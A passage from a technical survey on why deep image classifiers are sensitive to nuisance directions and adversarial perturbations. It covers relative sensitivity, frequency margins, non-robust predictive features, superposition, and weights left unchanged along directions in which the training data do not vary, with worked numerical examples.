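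A network can lose a response it has already learned. When the researchers briefly continued training the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on filtered images, its high-frequency margins grew long too. They also trained a network on a mixture of images containing only low frequencies and images containing only high frequencies. It scored 86.59% on the low-frequency images and 57.29% on the high-frequency ones. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to 10.01%, which is chance for ten classes. The boundaries it lost had done no harm on the low-frequency images, but the training data no longer supported them. Another 30 passes through the full mixture brought accuracy on the high-frequency images back to 59.11%. The researchers also found that adversarial training lengthens the margins, most of all at high frequencies.

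### Relative sensitivity

A long margin depends on how the network behaves far from any real image. Small changes give a more local measure. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, defines the relative sensitivity of a network f as

E‖f(x) − f(Tx)‖² / E‖f(x) − f(Gx)‖²,

where T makes a change that leaves the correct answer the same, G makes a generic change of the same average size, and E is the average over test inputs and changes. The function f can be the network's output or the activations of a layer inside it. If the irrelevant directions are straight, as in the artificial data above, T adds random noise in those directions only and G adds random noise in all directions.

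A relative sensitivity of 1 means the network responds to the nuisance as much as to a typical change of the same size, and a value near 0 means it has learned to ignore the nuisance. In the two-coordinate model, the average squared response to noise of a fixed length is proportional to b² when the noise is on n alone, and to (a² + b²)/2 when its direction is random. The relative sensitivity is the ratio of these, 2b²/(a² + b²). It is 0 for the correct model, with a = 1 and b = 0, and 1 when the weights are equal. For the model with a = 1 and b = 4 it is 1.88, so that model responds more to the nuisance than to a typical change.

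Dividing by the response to generic noise is essential. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) found that networks became more sensitive to random noise as they trained on more data, and that more accurate networks were generally more sensitive to small changes. They explain this with two training points that have different labels and lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, but far apart in irrelevant directions. A network that responds to the irrelevant directions can change its output gradually between the points. If it ignores those directions, its output has to change steeply across the narrow gap in the relevant direction.

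The first test of the measure uses a simple task in which the label depends on only one of 30 directions and alternates in stripes along it. As a network with one hidden layer trains, its weights turn towards that direction. The part of the weights that points elsewhere shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training examples, just as the leftover weights did in the linear calculation. Relative sensitivity involves the square of the response, so it should fall as 1/P, and in the experiment it does.

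Most nuisances in photographs, such as small shifts in the position of an eye or a wheel, follow curves in input space instead of straight lines. Petrini and colleagues therefore measured how networks respond to small, smooth distortions, like slightly stretching a picture printed on rubber. The pixels at the centre moved about one pixel's width on average.

Relative sensitivity to these distortions was close to 1 before training. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of modern convolutional networks, on four image datasets. Older designs did much worse. A fully connected network with four hidden layers was more sensitive after training than before, and LeNet's relative sensitivity fell below 1 only on CIFAR-10, to about 0.6.

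Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of relative sensitivity R and test error had a correlation of 0.97. The error was roughly 0.2√R, or 2% for R = 0.01 and 6% for R = 0.1. Neither the response to distortions nor the response to noise correlated nearly as well with the error on its own. This correlation doesn't establish that ignoring distortions makes a network accurate, since another property of the better designs might produce both. Relative sensitivity also depended on the number of training images, P. On CIFAR-10, it began to fall in the modern networks only after P reached about 1,000. The decline was then roughly compatible with 1/P over some range for ResNets, but not clearly so for EfficientNets.

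Petrini concludes that shallow, fully connected networks can learn to ignore straight irrelevant directions, including pixels at the edges of images, but handle curved nuisances badly. They do better on images when training hardly moves their weights from their random starting values. He argues that when the weights move further, they concentrate on a few input directions. This works when only a few directions matter, but with a curved nuisance the network tends to fit directions irrelevant to the task. Deep convolutional networks can learn filters that blur local detail, so the exact position of a feature matters less. In these networks, relative sensitivity falls gradually from layer to layer.

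### Synonyms and small shifts

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a synthetic task, the random hierarchy model, to study how deep networks learn to ignore nuisances that are not straight directions. A program starts from a class and replaces it with a group of s symbols, chosen from m possible groups. It then replaces each of those symbols with s lower-level symbols in the same way, and so on for L levels, so the finished input has s^L symbols. The m groups that can stand for the same symbol are synonyms, and no group can stand for two different symbols, so every input has exactly one correct class.

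Exchanging a group of symbols for its synonym is a nuisance change by construction. But changing a single symbol at any position in the input can change the label. A network therefore can't solve the task by ignoring some input coordinates, and has to learn which combinations of symbols are equivalent.

The number of possible inputs is n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), where n_c is the number of classes and d = s^L is the input length. With n_c = 8 classes, m = 8 synonyms, groups of size s = 2, and L = 3 levels, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. In the experiments, networks with a single hidden layer learned the task only when trained on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks needed about n_c·m^L examples, or 4,096 for these settings.

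Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much exchanging synonyms changed the second layer's activations, relative to how much the activations differed between two unrelated inputs. This sensitivity fell at about the same training-set size as the test error did. Because synonyms stand for the same symbol, they have the same statistical relationship to the class. In a small training set, random noise again hides this pattern. Once the set is large enough for the pattern to stand out, gradient descent can use it to group the synonyms.

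This mechanism requires that low-level groups carry some information about the label on their own. Petrini reports that deep networks do little better than guessing on versions of the task in which individual symbols carry no such information, unless the vocabulary is tiny. Individual words also carry no information about the label in the evenly mixed reviews with negated verbs.

Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blank positions around the informative symbols. A symbol can then move slightly within its allotted space without changing the class, roughly like a small distortion in an image. Networks learned the task at the same training-set size at which they became insensitive to both these shifts and exchanges of synonyms. This held for several kinds of network, including fully connected ones. Shifting a group of symbols or exchanging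 it for a synonym does not change its statistical relationship to the class, so gradient descent can merge all the variants at once.

If photographs have a similar structure, a network that ignores small distortions would also have learned how parts combine into objects. This would explain why sensitivity to distortions tracks test error so closely. Tomasini and Wyart could not check this on photographs because they had no established way to swap visual "synonyms". They suggest using image generators that can alter small features while keeping the overall content.

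### Directions that an architecture favours

What a network ignores depends on more than its data. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues tested convolutional networks on datasets with a single informative direction v. Each input was +v or −v, depending on the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3 in every other direction. In a 32 by 32 image, the noise has a length of about 96, while the signal has a length of 1. But there was no noise along v, so a linear rule could classify every input correctly.

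The researchers made many datasets that were equally easy in principle, each with a different wave pattern carrying the label. They trained several well-known architectures on 10,000 examples from each dataset. All the networks except LeNet fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new inputs depended heavily on which pattern carried the label. DenseNet, the largest, succeeded with only a few patterns and did worse than logistic regression.

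Much of the difference came from pooling layers, which average neighbouring values and keep only some of the results. Discarding the rest makes some fine patterns look identical to coarser ones, so noise at one frequency can overlap with the signal at another. Pooling also slows training in directions to which the network initially responds weakly. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, accuracy became much more even across the patterns.

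*Neural Anisotropy Directions* uses its title as the name for an architecture's preferred input directions, ranked in order. One can estimate these directions without any training by averaging the matrix ggᵀ over many sets of random weights, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The eigenvectors of the average, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are the directions ordered from the untrained architecture's strongest response to its weakest. Networks did best when the label lay along a direction near the top of the ranking. The paper also reports that the ranking helps to determine which features convolutional networks use on CIFAR-10.

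These results differ from those of the frequency swap, in which margins followed the data, probably because the datasets contained different amounts of usable signal. Photographs contain many features that predict the label, some of them strongly, so a network can still use some of them after a swap. In the single-direction datasets, the only signal was about a hundredth the size of the noise, so the architecture's inductive bias could affect the outcome much more.

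Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, extended the idea to curved boundaries. They placed two classes on concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space and filled the other dimensions with noise. A sufficiently wide fully connected network could learn to separate the circles at any orientation of the plane, but a ResNet-18 seldom could when the orientation was random.

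Their explanation also starts from the averaged gradient matrix. They argue that, at the start of training, variation in the data changes the network's sensitivity only to the extent that it lies along directions to which the architecture already responds. For a ResNet, many directions are nearly absent from the matrix, and sensitivity along them hardly changes. They showed this at initialisation for simple networks and hypothesised that it holds for the rest of training, with support from experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10. When one axis of the circles lay along such a direction, the ResNet missed the signal there and fitted noise in other directions to reduce its training error. A network can therefore be insensitive to a direction that carries the label because of its architecture rather than its training data.

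## Why networks respond to nuisances that predict the label

A classifier should ignore some directions that predict the label, as well as those that carry no information about it. For instance, a standard network trained on shiftMNIST came to rely on an extra pixel that gave away the digit. A common argument is that such failures are a normal result of successful training. Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, and some of these features mean nothing to the oracle, so a well-trained network will be sensitive to them too.

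### From prediction to sensitivity

The first premise holds because the loss doesn't depend on whether a person would use the same evidence. For example, a dataset might have two coordinates, t and n, where t is always +1 or −1, n is always +4 or −4, and both have the same sign as the label. If a linear classifier's weights start at zero, every example changes them in the ratio 1 to 4 in the first training step, and further training keeps that ratio. The result is the overly sensitive model with a = 1 and b = 4, which gives n the larger weight only because n takes larger values.

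The second premise has to be checked for each dataset. It holds for the word "pizza" in the restaurant reviews, and it may hold for scanner marks on X-rays.

The conclusion doesn't always follow, even if both premises are true. In the example above, a model that used t alone would also make no errors, so a model can reach a low loss with or without being sensitive to n. A low loss requires sensitivity only when n has direct influence, meaning that it adds information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. This is probably common in photographs, because blur, shadow or an obstruction can hide the features a person would use.

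Ilyas and colleagues analyse a classification task of this kind, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. Suppose t averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while n averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their random variations are independent. Either coordinate alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and both together give it 92% of the time, so a classifier that ignored n would lose 8 percentage points of accuracy.

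The best weight for each coordinate is its average divided by its variance, which is 1 for t and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for n. The classifier is therefore ten times as sensitive to n as to t, although they predict the label equally well. In general, a faint but reliable feature makes the classifier very sensitive to shifts in that feature's direction. Here, shifting n by 0.2 against the label reduces accuracy to 50%, while t would have to shift by 2 to have the same effect.

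### A lower limit on the response

Rajput derives a similar result for a network's internal representation. He divides the network into an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a decoder, which turns those activations into the output. The decoder has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves.

The labels are numbers generated by

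y = w_s·s + ρ(w_n·n) + noise,

where s is the signal and n the nuisance. The coordinates of both are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weight vectors w_s and w_n have length 1. Under squared error, the best predictor is the average of y for a given input, which is w_s·s + ρ(w_n·n). Its slope along w_n is ρ, so a short step of length ε in that direction has to change the output by ρε. Since the decoder can magnify the encoder's movement by at most L, the encoder has to move at a rate of at least ρ/L along w_n.

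Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate. The average squared distance that the encoder's activations then move is called the drift. To first order, it equals σ² times the average sum of squared entries in the encoder's Jacobian. The response along w_n alone contributes at least ρ²/L² to that sum, which gives

drift ≥ σ²ρ²/L².

With ρ = 0.5 and L = 2, the encoder's output must change at a rate of at least 0.25 along w_n. For input noise with σ = 0.1, the drift is at least 0.01 × 0.0625 = 0.000625. A predictor that ignores n leaves the term ρ(w_n·n) unexplained, which adds ρ² = 0.25 to the squared error. More data or longer training can't remove the lower bound on drift, because it applies even to the best possible predictor.

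The floor depends on how the scaling is split between the encoder and decoder. If L were 20 instead of 2, the encoder could compress n ten times as much and the decoder could magnify it again. The floor would be a hundred times lower, but the output's slope along n would still be 0.5. Drift is also not necessarily a fault, because the encoder has to respond to the signal too. Applying the same reasoning to s and n together gives a floor of σ²(1 + ρ²)/L², or 0.003125 with these numbers, and the nuisance accounts for only a fifth of it.

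The published theorem multiplies the floor by a constant, C(P), which is supposed to depend on the strength of the signal. The proof never derives this factor, and Rajput calls it an artefact of how he wrote the bound. He notes that it equals 1 when the weight vectors have length 1, but for other lengths the bound with this factor can fail. For example, if the signal's weight were 3 and ρ were 2, C(P) would be 9 and the floor would be 36σ²/L². But an encoder that outputs the best prediction divided by L, with a decoder that multiplies by L, has a drift of only 13σ²/L².

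The result comes from a single-author preprint, and the proof covers only squared error in the linear Gaussian model, for a network flexible enough to reach the best predictor. Without the first-order approximation, Rajput proves a floor only half as large, and only for small σ. He describes his extension to other losses as qualitative. On a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), he found the bound loose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The proof doesn't depend on n being a nuisance, so the same floor would apply if n were what people cared about.

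### The directions that carry a network's accuracy

If the argument holds for image networks, they should be easiest to fool along directions they also use to classify ordinary pictures. Jetley, Lord and Torr tested this in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) by looking at how decision boundaries curve.

For each class c, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and used DeepFool to move each one to the nearest boundary with c. There they calculated the second derivatives of the score for c minus the score for the competing class. They averaged the resulting matrices over many images and used the eigenvectors of the average as directions. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature along its direction. Along a direction with strong positive curvature, the score difference grows roughly with the square of the step, so a long enough step either way should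 lead into class c. A long enough step along a direction with strong negative curvature should lead out of the class, and a step along a flat direction should have little effect.

The class scores change as predicted. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, one of the directions for "frog" looks like diamond-shaped stripes. Adding a faint version of this pattern to a picture of a deer makes the network label it a frog, and subtracting the pattern from images also raises their frog scores. Moving frog images along another direction makes the network assign them to other classes. Along either direction, the curve of the frog score has almost the same shape for every starting image and is only shifted up or down, so the network's response to the pattern hardly depends on what else is in the picture. Along the flat directions, the class scores stay the same over a wide range of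 step lengths.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen set of directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions was enough for the network to classify most images as before. With only these directions kept, accuracy was nearly the same on test images as on training images, so the network had learned patterns that generalise, not just quirks of the training set. Perturbations from several standard attacks also lay mostly in these directions.

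If this explanation is correct, removing vulnerable directions will reduce accuracy. The researchers tested this by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Resizing removes fine detail, including part of any adversarial perturbation. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes.

| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy on unattacked images | Fooling rate, original perturbation | Fooling rate, perturbation 10 times as large |
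|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 100 pixels reduced accuracy by nearly 10 points. Most of the substantial protection it seemed to offer disappeared when the researchers enlarged the perturbations they had computed for the original network. The enlarged perturbations still averaged only about 1.5% of the length of the average image vector. An attack designed for the network with the resizing step included needed even smaller perturbations.

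These experiments support the first premise better than the second. Fine detail helps people recognise objects too, so the lost accuracy does not show that the removed directions were nuisances. Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to different sets of directions and found that it needed the smallest perturbations when the part of the image retained by those directions showed a recognisable object. They concluded that the problem is how the network uses features, rather than the features themselves, because it adds up simple responses to them while a person judges the picture in some more complicated way. On this view, an attack can exploit a task-relevant direction as easily as a nuisance.

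### Learning from features that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues tested the second premise by building training sets in which only features invisible to people should predict the label. In one construction, they took a CIFAR-10 image x with label y and a second training image chosen at random. They adjusted the second image's pixels until a standard network's activations just before the logits were nearly the same for both images. They labeled the adjusted image y, although it still looked mostly like the randomly chosen one. They repeated this for the whole training set. To make a "robust" dataset for comparison, they followed the same procedure with an adversarially trained network.

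New networks were then trained on each dataset without adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with and without adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Matched to an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% |

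So a network can reach nearly 88% accuracy after training on images whose labels look wrong to people. The last row shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the data contain mainly features a robust network uses.

The better-known construction uses adversarial examples. The researchers chose a target class for each image, added a perturbation of length up to 0.5 to make a standard network assign it to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labelled "cat". When the targets were random, a network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, against 10% for guessing.

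Even with random targets, an attack towards "cat" might make an image look very slightly more like a cat to people too, and a network could learn from that resemblance. In a response to the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that this effect can account for a small amount of accuracy.

A second version closes the loophole by always using the next class in the list as the target. Every picture of one class is then labeled as the next, so a network that relied on visible content would get every original test image wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right. On a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. These figures are harder to compare with guessing, because more than half of the ImageNet categories in the set are breeds of dog.

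In a linear classifier, many faint features can together outweigh a strong one. Suppose each input has one coordinate t, equal to +1 or −1, and k faint coordinates, each equal to +0.1 or −0.1. In the original data, every coordinate has the sign of the label. After relabelling, the faint coordinates agree with the new label and t has the opposite sign. One training step on the relabelled data, starting from zero weights, gives weights proportional to −1 for t and 0.1 for each faint coordinate. A positive-class test image from the original data then scores −1 + 0.01k, which is positive once k exceeds 100. An attacker who could change each coordinate by just over 0.1 could flip the sign of every faint coordinate.

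Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with other architectures also learned from the images matched to a standard network's activations. This makes it less likely that the altered images merely pass the first network's weights to the second. The researchers also trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. If two networks learn the same faint features, changing those features affects both, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool another, an effect called transfer.

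These features may mean something to people after all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images, so people may perceive some of the patterns that networks use. But the oracle depends only on naming what is in the picture, which is a different task from guessing a machine's answer.

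### Perturbations that teach nothing, and interference

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that avoid predictive features. His perturbations fool one network but do not transfer to others. Ilyas and colleagues report that a network trained on these examples does not become a good classifier, and they therefore claim only that predictive features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

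Another cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 changes the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

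Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in a task where they could calculate the correct answer for any input. Each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network is linear and passes every input through a layer with fewer units than classes.

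For example, this can cause errors when a network has two units to represent four classes. Suppose it represents them as right, up, left and down on a plane. Each class's score is then the evidence for it minus the evidence for the opposite class. An input with evidence 1.0 for "right" and 0.8 for "up" is correctly classified as "right". Adding 0.3 for "left" leaves "right" with the most evidence but lowers its score to 0.7, below the 0.8 for "up", so the output changes to "up". The evidence for "left" changes the answer even though it is irrelevant to whether "right" or "up" is correct. With four units, each class could have its own axis and this error would not occur.

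In experiments, the perturbations found by gradient attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is an exact match). When the layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

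The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. They measured how each successful attack changed the logits of classes other than the original and the new one, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten. But these correlations describe how the logits move during an attack and don't explain why the attack works. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, one for each class.

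In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. They had no direct measure of superposition for ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were better for networks that were more adversarially robust.

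Gorton and Lewis also suggest another reading of the relabelled images, in which the perturbations contain interfering mixtures of features that are each useful for classification, and a second network can learn from these mixtures.

### What would distinguish the accounts

Several of these results fit both explanations. If adversarial training makes a network drop faint predictive features, the network has fewer features to represent and its activations should be easier to reconstruct, so the ResNet-18 result does not favour superposition. The synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues contains no predictive nuisances, since the oracle uses every input coordinate as evidence, so both accounts predict the observed lack of successful attacks on the wider network. The robustness gained from the edited CIFAR-10 images fits the account based on predictive features, but superposition could also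 explain it if the edited images gave the network fewer features to pack.

A more decisive experiment would vary the data and the network separately. Researchers could make two versions of a synthetic dataset, one with a faint added signal that predicts the label and one without, and train networks of different widths on each. If vulnerability depends mainly on predictive nuisances, wide networks trained with the signal should remain vulnerable to changes along it. If vulnerability depends mainly on interference, it should decrease as the networks get wider, with or without the signal.

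The two-coordinate Gaussian example has only two features and nothing forces them to overlap, yet the best classifier is still highly sensitive to n. In the four-class example, interference causes an error without any predictive nuisance. Either cause is therefore enough on its own in theory, but it is not yet known how much each contributes in real image networks.

Another test would use unaltered natural images. If an attack exploits a predictive feature, the strength of that feature in these images should help predict their labels, even for images the attacked network has never seen. If the attack works through interference instead, this need not be true. The test would be hard to carry out when the relevant pattern changes from image to image, as it would for a feature that moves with the object.

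For photographs, the closest thing to a test so far is the vision transformer with ten units for ten classes. Overlap between its class directions explained little about the attacks that succeeded. This is evidence against interference in the final layer being the main cause in that model, but earlier layers could still contain much of it. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-size network, so they could not test whether removing it would make such a network robust.

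## Directions in which the training data do not vary

The corner pixels of MNIST images are black in every training example, so their brightness carries no information about the digit. Random noise that varies between images is also uninformative, but responding to it raises a network's loss, because the noise sometimes pushes a score the wrong way. A response to a corner pixel does not raise the training loss, however strong it is, because the pixel is always black.

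### Weights that keep their starting values

In a linear model with score w·x, the loss depends on the weights only through the score, so its gradient for one example is a number multiplied by the input x. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), and labels y of +1 and −1, a gradient step of size η changes the weights by

η y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

After any number of steps, the weights equal their starting values w₀ plus some combination of the training inputs:

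w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_N x_N.

If a direction v is orthogonal to every training input, each product xᵢ·v is zero. Then w·v = w₀·v, so training never changes the model's response along v.

Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 and equals the label, and the other 999 are always 0. Training has raised the first weight to 3, while the other 999 weights keep their random starting values, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. These 999 weights form a vector of length 0.1 × √999, or about 3.16. An input with +1 on the first coordinate scores 3. Reducing that score to zero by changing only the first coordinate takes a step of length 1. A step in the direction opposite to the vector of 999 weights lowers the score by 3.16 per unit of length, so it only needs a length of 0.95, which changes each of the 999 coordinates by about 0.03.

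The model still classifies every test example correctly, because test examples also have zeros in those 999 dimensions. Random noise is also a poor way to find the weakness. A random direction within these dimensions changes the score by only about 0.1 per unit of length, so flipping the answer would typically take a step of length 30.

If those coordinates contained noise with a standard deviation of 1 instead of zeros, a model with the same weights would misclassify about 17% of examples, and training would reduce those weights.

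The derivation requires v to be at right angles to the inputs themselves, not just to the differences between them. If the 999 coordinates were always 0.5, training could change their weights, but only all by the same amount, which acts like adding a constant to the score. The weights along the other 998 directions would keep their starting values. The derivation also assumes ordinary gradient descent. Adam, a common alternative, rescales the step for each coordinate separately, so it can change weights along unvarying directions that aren't aligned with the coordinate axes.

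### Networks with a hidden layer

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The data lie in a subspace of the D-dimensional input space, leaving ℓ directions at right angles to all the data. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, whose weights start with variance 1/D. The second layer's weights stay fixed at ±1/√m.

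The gradient with respect to a hidden unit's weights is again a scalar multiple of the input, so training never changes the components of those weights in the ℓ directions where the data do not vary. With high probability, the output's gradient with respect to the input has a component in those directions of length at least √(kℓ/(2mD)), where k is the number of units active for the given input. For D = 784 inputs, data in a 32-dimensional subspace (ℓ = 752) and half the units active (k = m/2), this lower bound is 0.49.

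A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that the answer will flip, because other units can switch on or off along the way. The main theorem therefore constructs a particular step. It adds up the leftover weights of the units that oppose the current answer and subtracts those of the units that support it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this step raises the input of every opposing unit and lowers that of every supporting one. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²D), then with high probability a step z of this kind flips the answer, and

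‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |F(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ),

where F(x) is the output and k′ counts the active units that oppose the current answer. The direction of z is the same for every input in the subspace, and only its length varies.

The condition is severe, allowing at most three hidden units for 784 inputs and a 32-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues call it a technical limitation of their proof. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and opposed, the bound is about 46 times the output, so even an output of 1 gives a bound greater than 28, the distance between an all-black and an all-white MNIST image. The theorem is more useful for showing how the quantities grow with the input dimension D. An input's length grows as √D if its coordinates keep their size, while the output for the examples nearest the boundary grows much more slowly, so the step becomes small relative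 to the input's length.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this effect disappears if training runs to convergence. On separable data, the logistic loss keeps falling as the trained weights grow, so they grow without limit and the leftover weights become a negligible share of the total. In the 1,000-coordinate example, raising the first weight from 3 to 10 would lengthen the step needed in the unvarying directions from 0.95 to 3.16. But that weight grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, so the increase would take roughly a thousand times as much training. The objection is correct in the limit, but the leftover weights can still matter in networks trained in practice.

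### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

A dataset's ambient dimension is its number of input coordinates, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary locally. Haldar and colleagues proved that a larger gap between the two can make a network more vulnerable even after training has converged. The data in their proof form labelled clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and each cluster has its own small random shift in the full input space.

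As the gap grows, the upper bound on the Euclidean size of an off-manifold attack levels off, while the ℓ∞ bound falls to zero because the same Euclidean length is spread over more coordinates and changes each one less. The proof depends on the shifts, however. They differ between clusters, so they help to predict the label, and the attack adds them up with signs given by the labels. In effect, the theorem describes many small, predictive nuisances rather than initial weights that training left unchanged.

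To test this on images, the researchers added grey borders to MNIST digits, which preserves the distance between any two images. Wider borders made the networks easier to fool. Part of this effect was inevitable under an ℓ∞ limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel by a fixed amount gains from having more pixels. But the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool the networks also fell before levelling off. In another test, the researchers trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. From 64 to 320 pixels per side, the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

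### Shrinking the leftover response

The simplest remedy is to start with smaller weights. In the 1,000-coordinate example, reducing the starting standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the necessary step from 0.95 to 9.5.

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. Because the data contribute no gradient to the leftover weights, each gradient step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.001, they shrink tenfold in about 2,300 steps. The weight on the task coordinate also decays, but the gradient from the data counteracts this.

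Adding fresh noise to the inputs at each step has a similar effect. Under squared error, noise e with standard deviation s in every coordinate gives an average loss of

E[(w·(x + e) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖²,

which is the original loss plus an L2 penalty. The noise supplies the missing variation, so a response in any direction now has a cost.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initialisation on a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 directions. Attacks then had to be larger to succeed, both when they were confined to the unvarying directions and when they could use any direction. The size needed for attacks confined to the 32 data directions hardly changed.

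Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works in the same way as added noise, by filling a ball around each image so that the training data vary in every direction. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations produced during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency content, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies.

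### Why low-pass training left networks robust

The low-pass experiment contradicts the simple derivation. Its CIFAR-10 training images had no high-frequency content, so training should have preserved the network's initial response to high frequencies. Instead, the margins at those frequencies became large. Convolution, weight decay and the scale of the initial weights could each help explain this.

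A convolutional filter uses the same few weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a combination of small patches rather than whole images. A direction can be absent from the images and still be present in the patches. For example, three neighbouring pixels in a smooth image might have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the fine pattern +1, −2, +1 and adding the results gives 0.1, not zero. Low-frequency images can therefore train the same weights that respond to high frequencies. This doesn't explain why the trained response to high frequencies should be weak. A fixed preference for coarse patterns can't explain it either, because when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from MNIST instead, the margins at low frequencies grew.

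The low-pass networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 for 50 passes through the data, in batches of 128. The step size peaked at 0.21, and momentum of 0.9 made the effective step about ten times as large. In a single linear layer, these settings would shrink a leftover weight to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. Weight decay alone could therefore have removed such weights from the low-pass networks, but the paper reports no matching run without it.

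A small starting scale can't fully explain the lack of response to high frequencies, because a network that already responded to them lost that response when it continued training on low-pass images. Under the linear derivation without weight decay, the network would have kept that response. In the related experiment where a network forgot how to classify high-frequency images, the same rough calculation suggests that weight decay would leave about a quarter of the original weight after 30 passes. Weight decay in one layer therefore seems too weak to explain the forgetting, although decay in many layers could add up, and changes to shared filters could have contributed.

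These convolutional networks, trained with weight decay, had long margins in frequency bands that contained no training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out the architecture and the training algorithm as explanations. The frequency swap supports this for directions in which images vary, but it provides little evidence about directions in which they do not, since the swapped images still varied at every frequency. A better test would be to train convolutional and fully connected networks on the same low-pass images, with and without weight decay, and with several scales of starting weights. According to the derivation, a fully connected network with large starting weights and no weight decay should have the shortest high-frequency margins.

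Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) note in *Not all solutions are created equal* that even when a linear network fits its training data perfectly, its weights on unobserved input directions can take any value unless something else, such as a penalty on their size, constrains them.

### Do real images lie near a low-dimensional surface?

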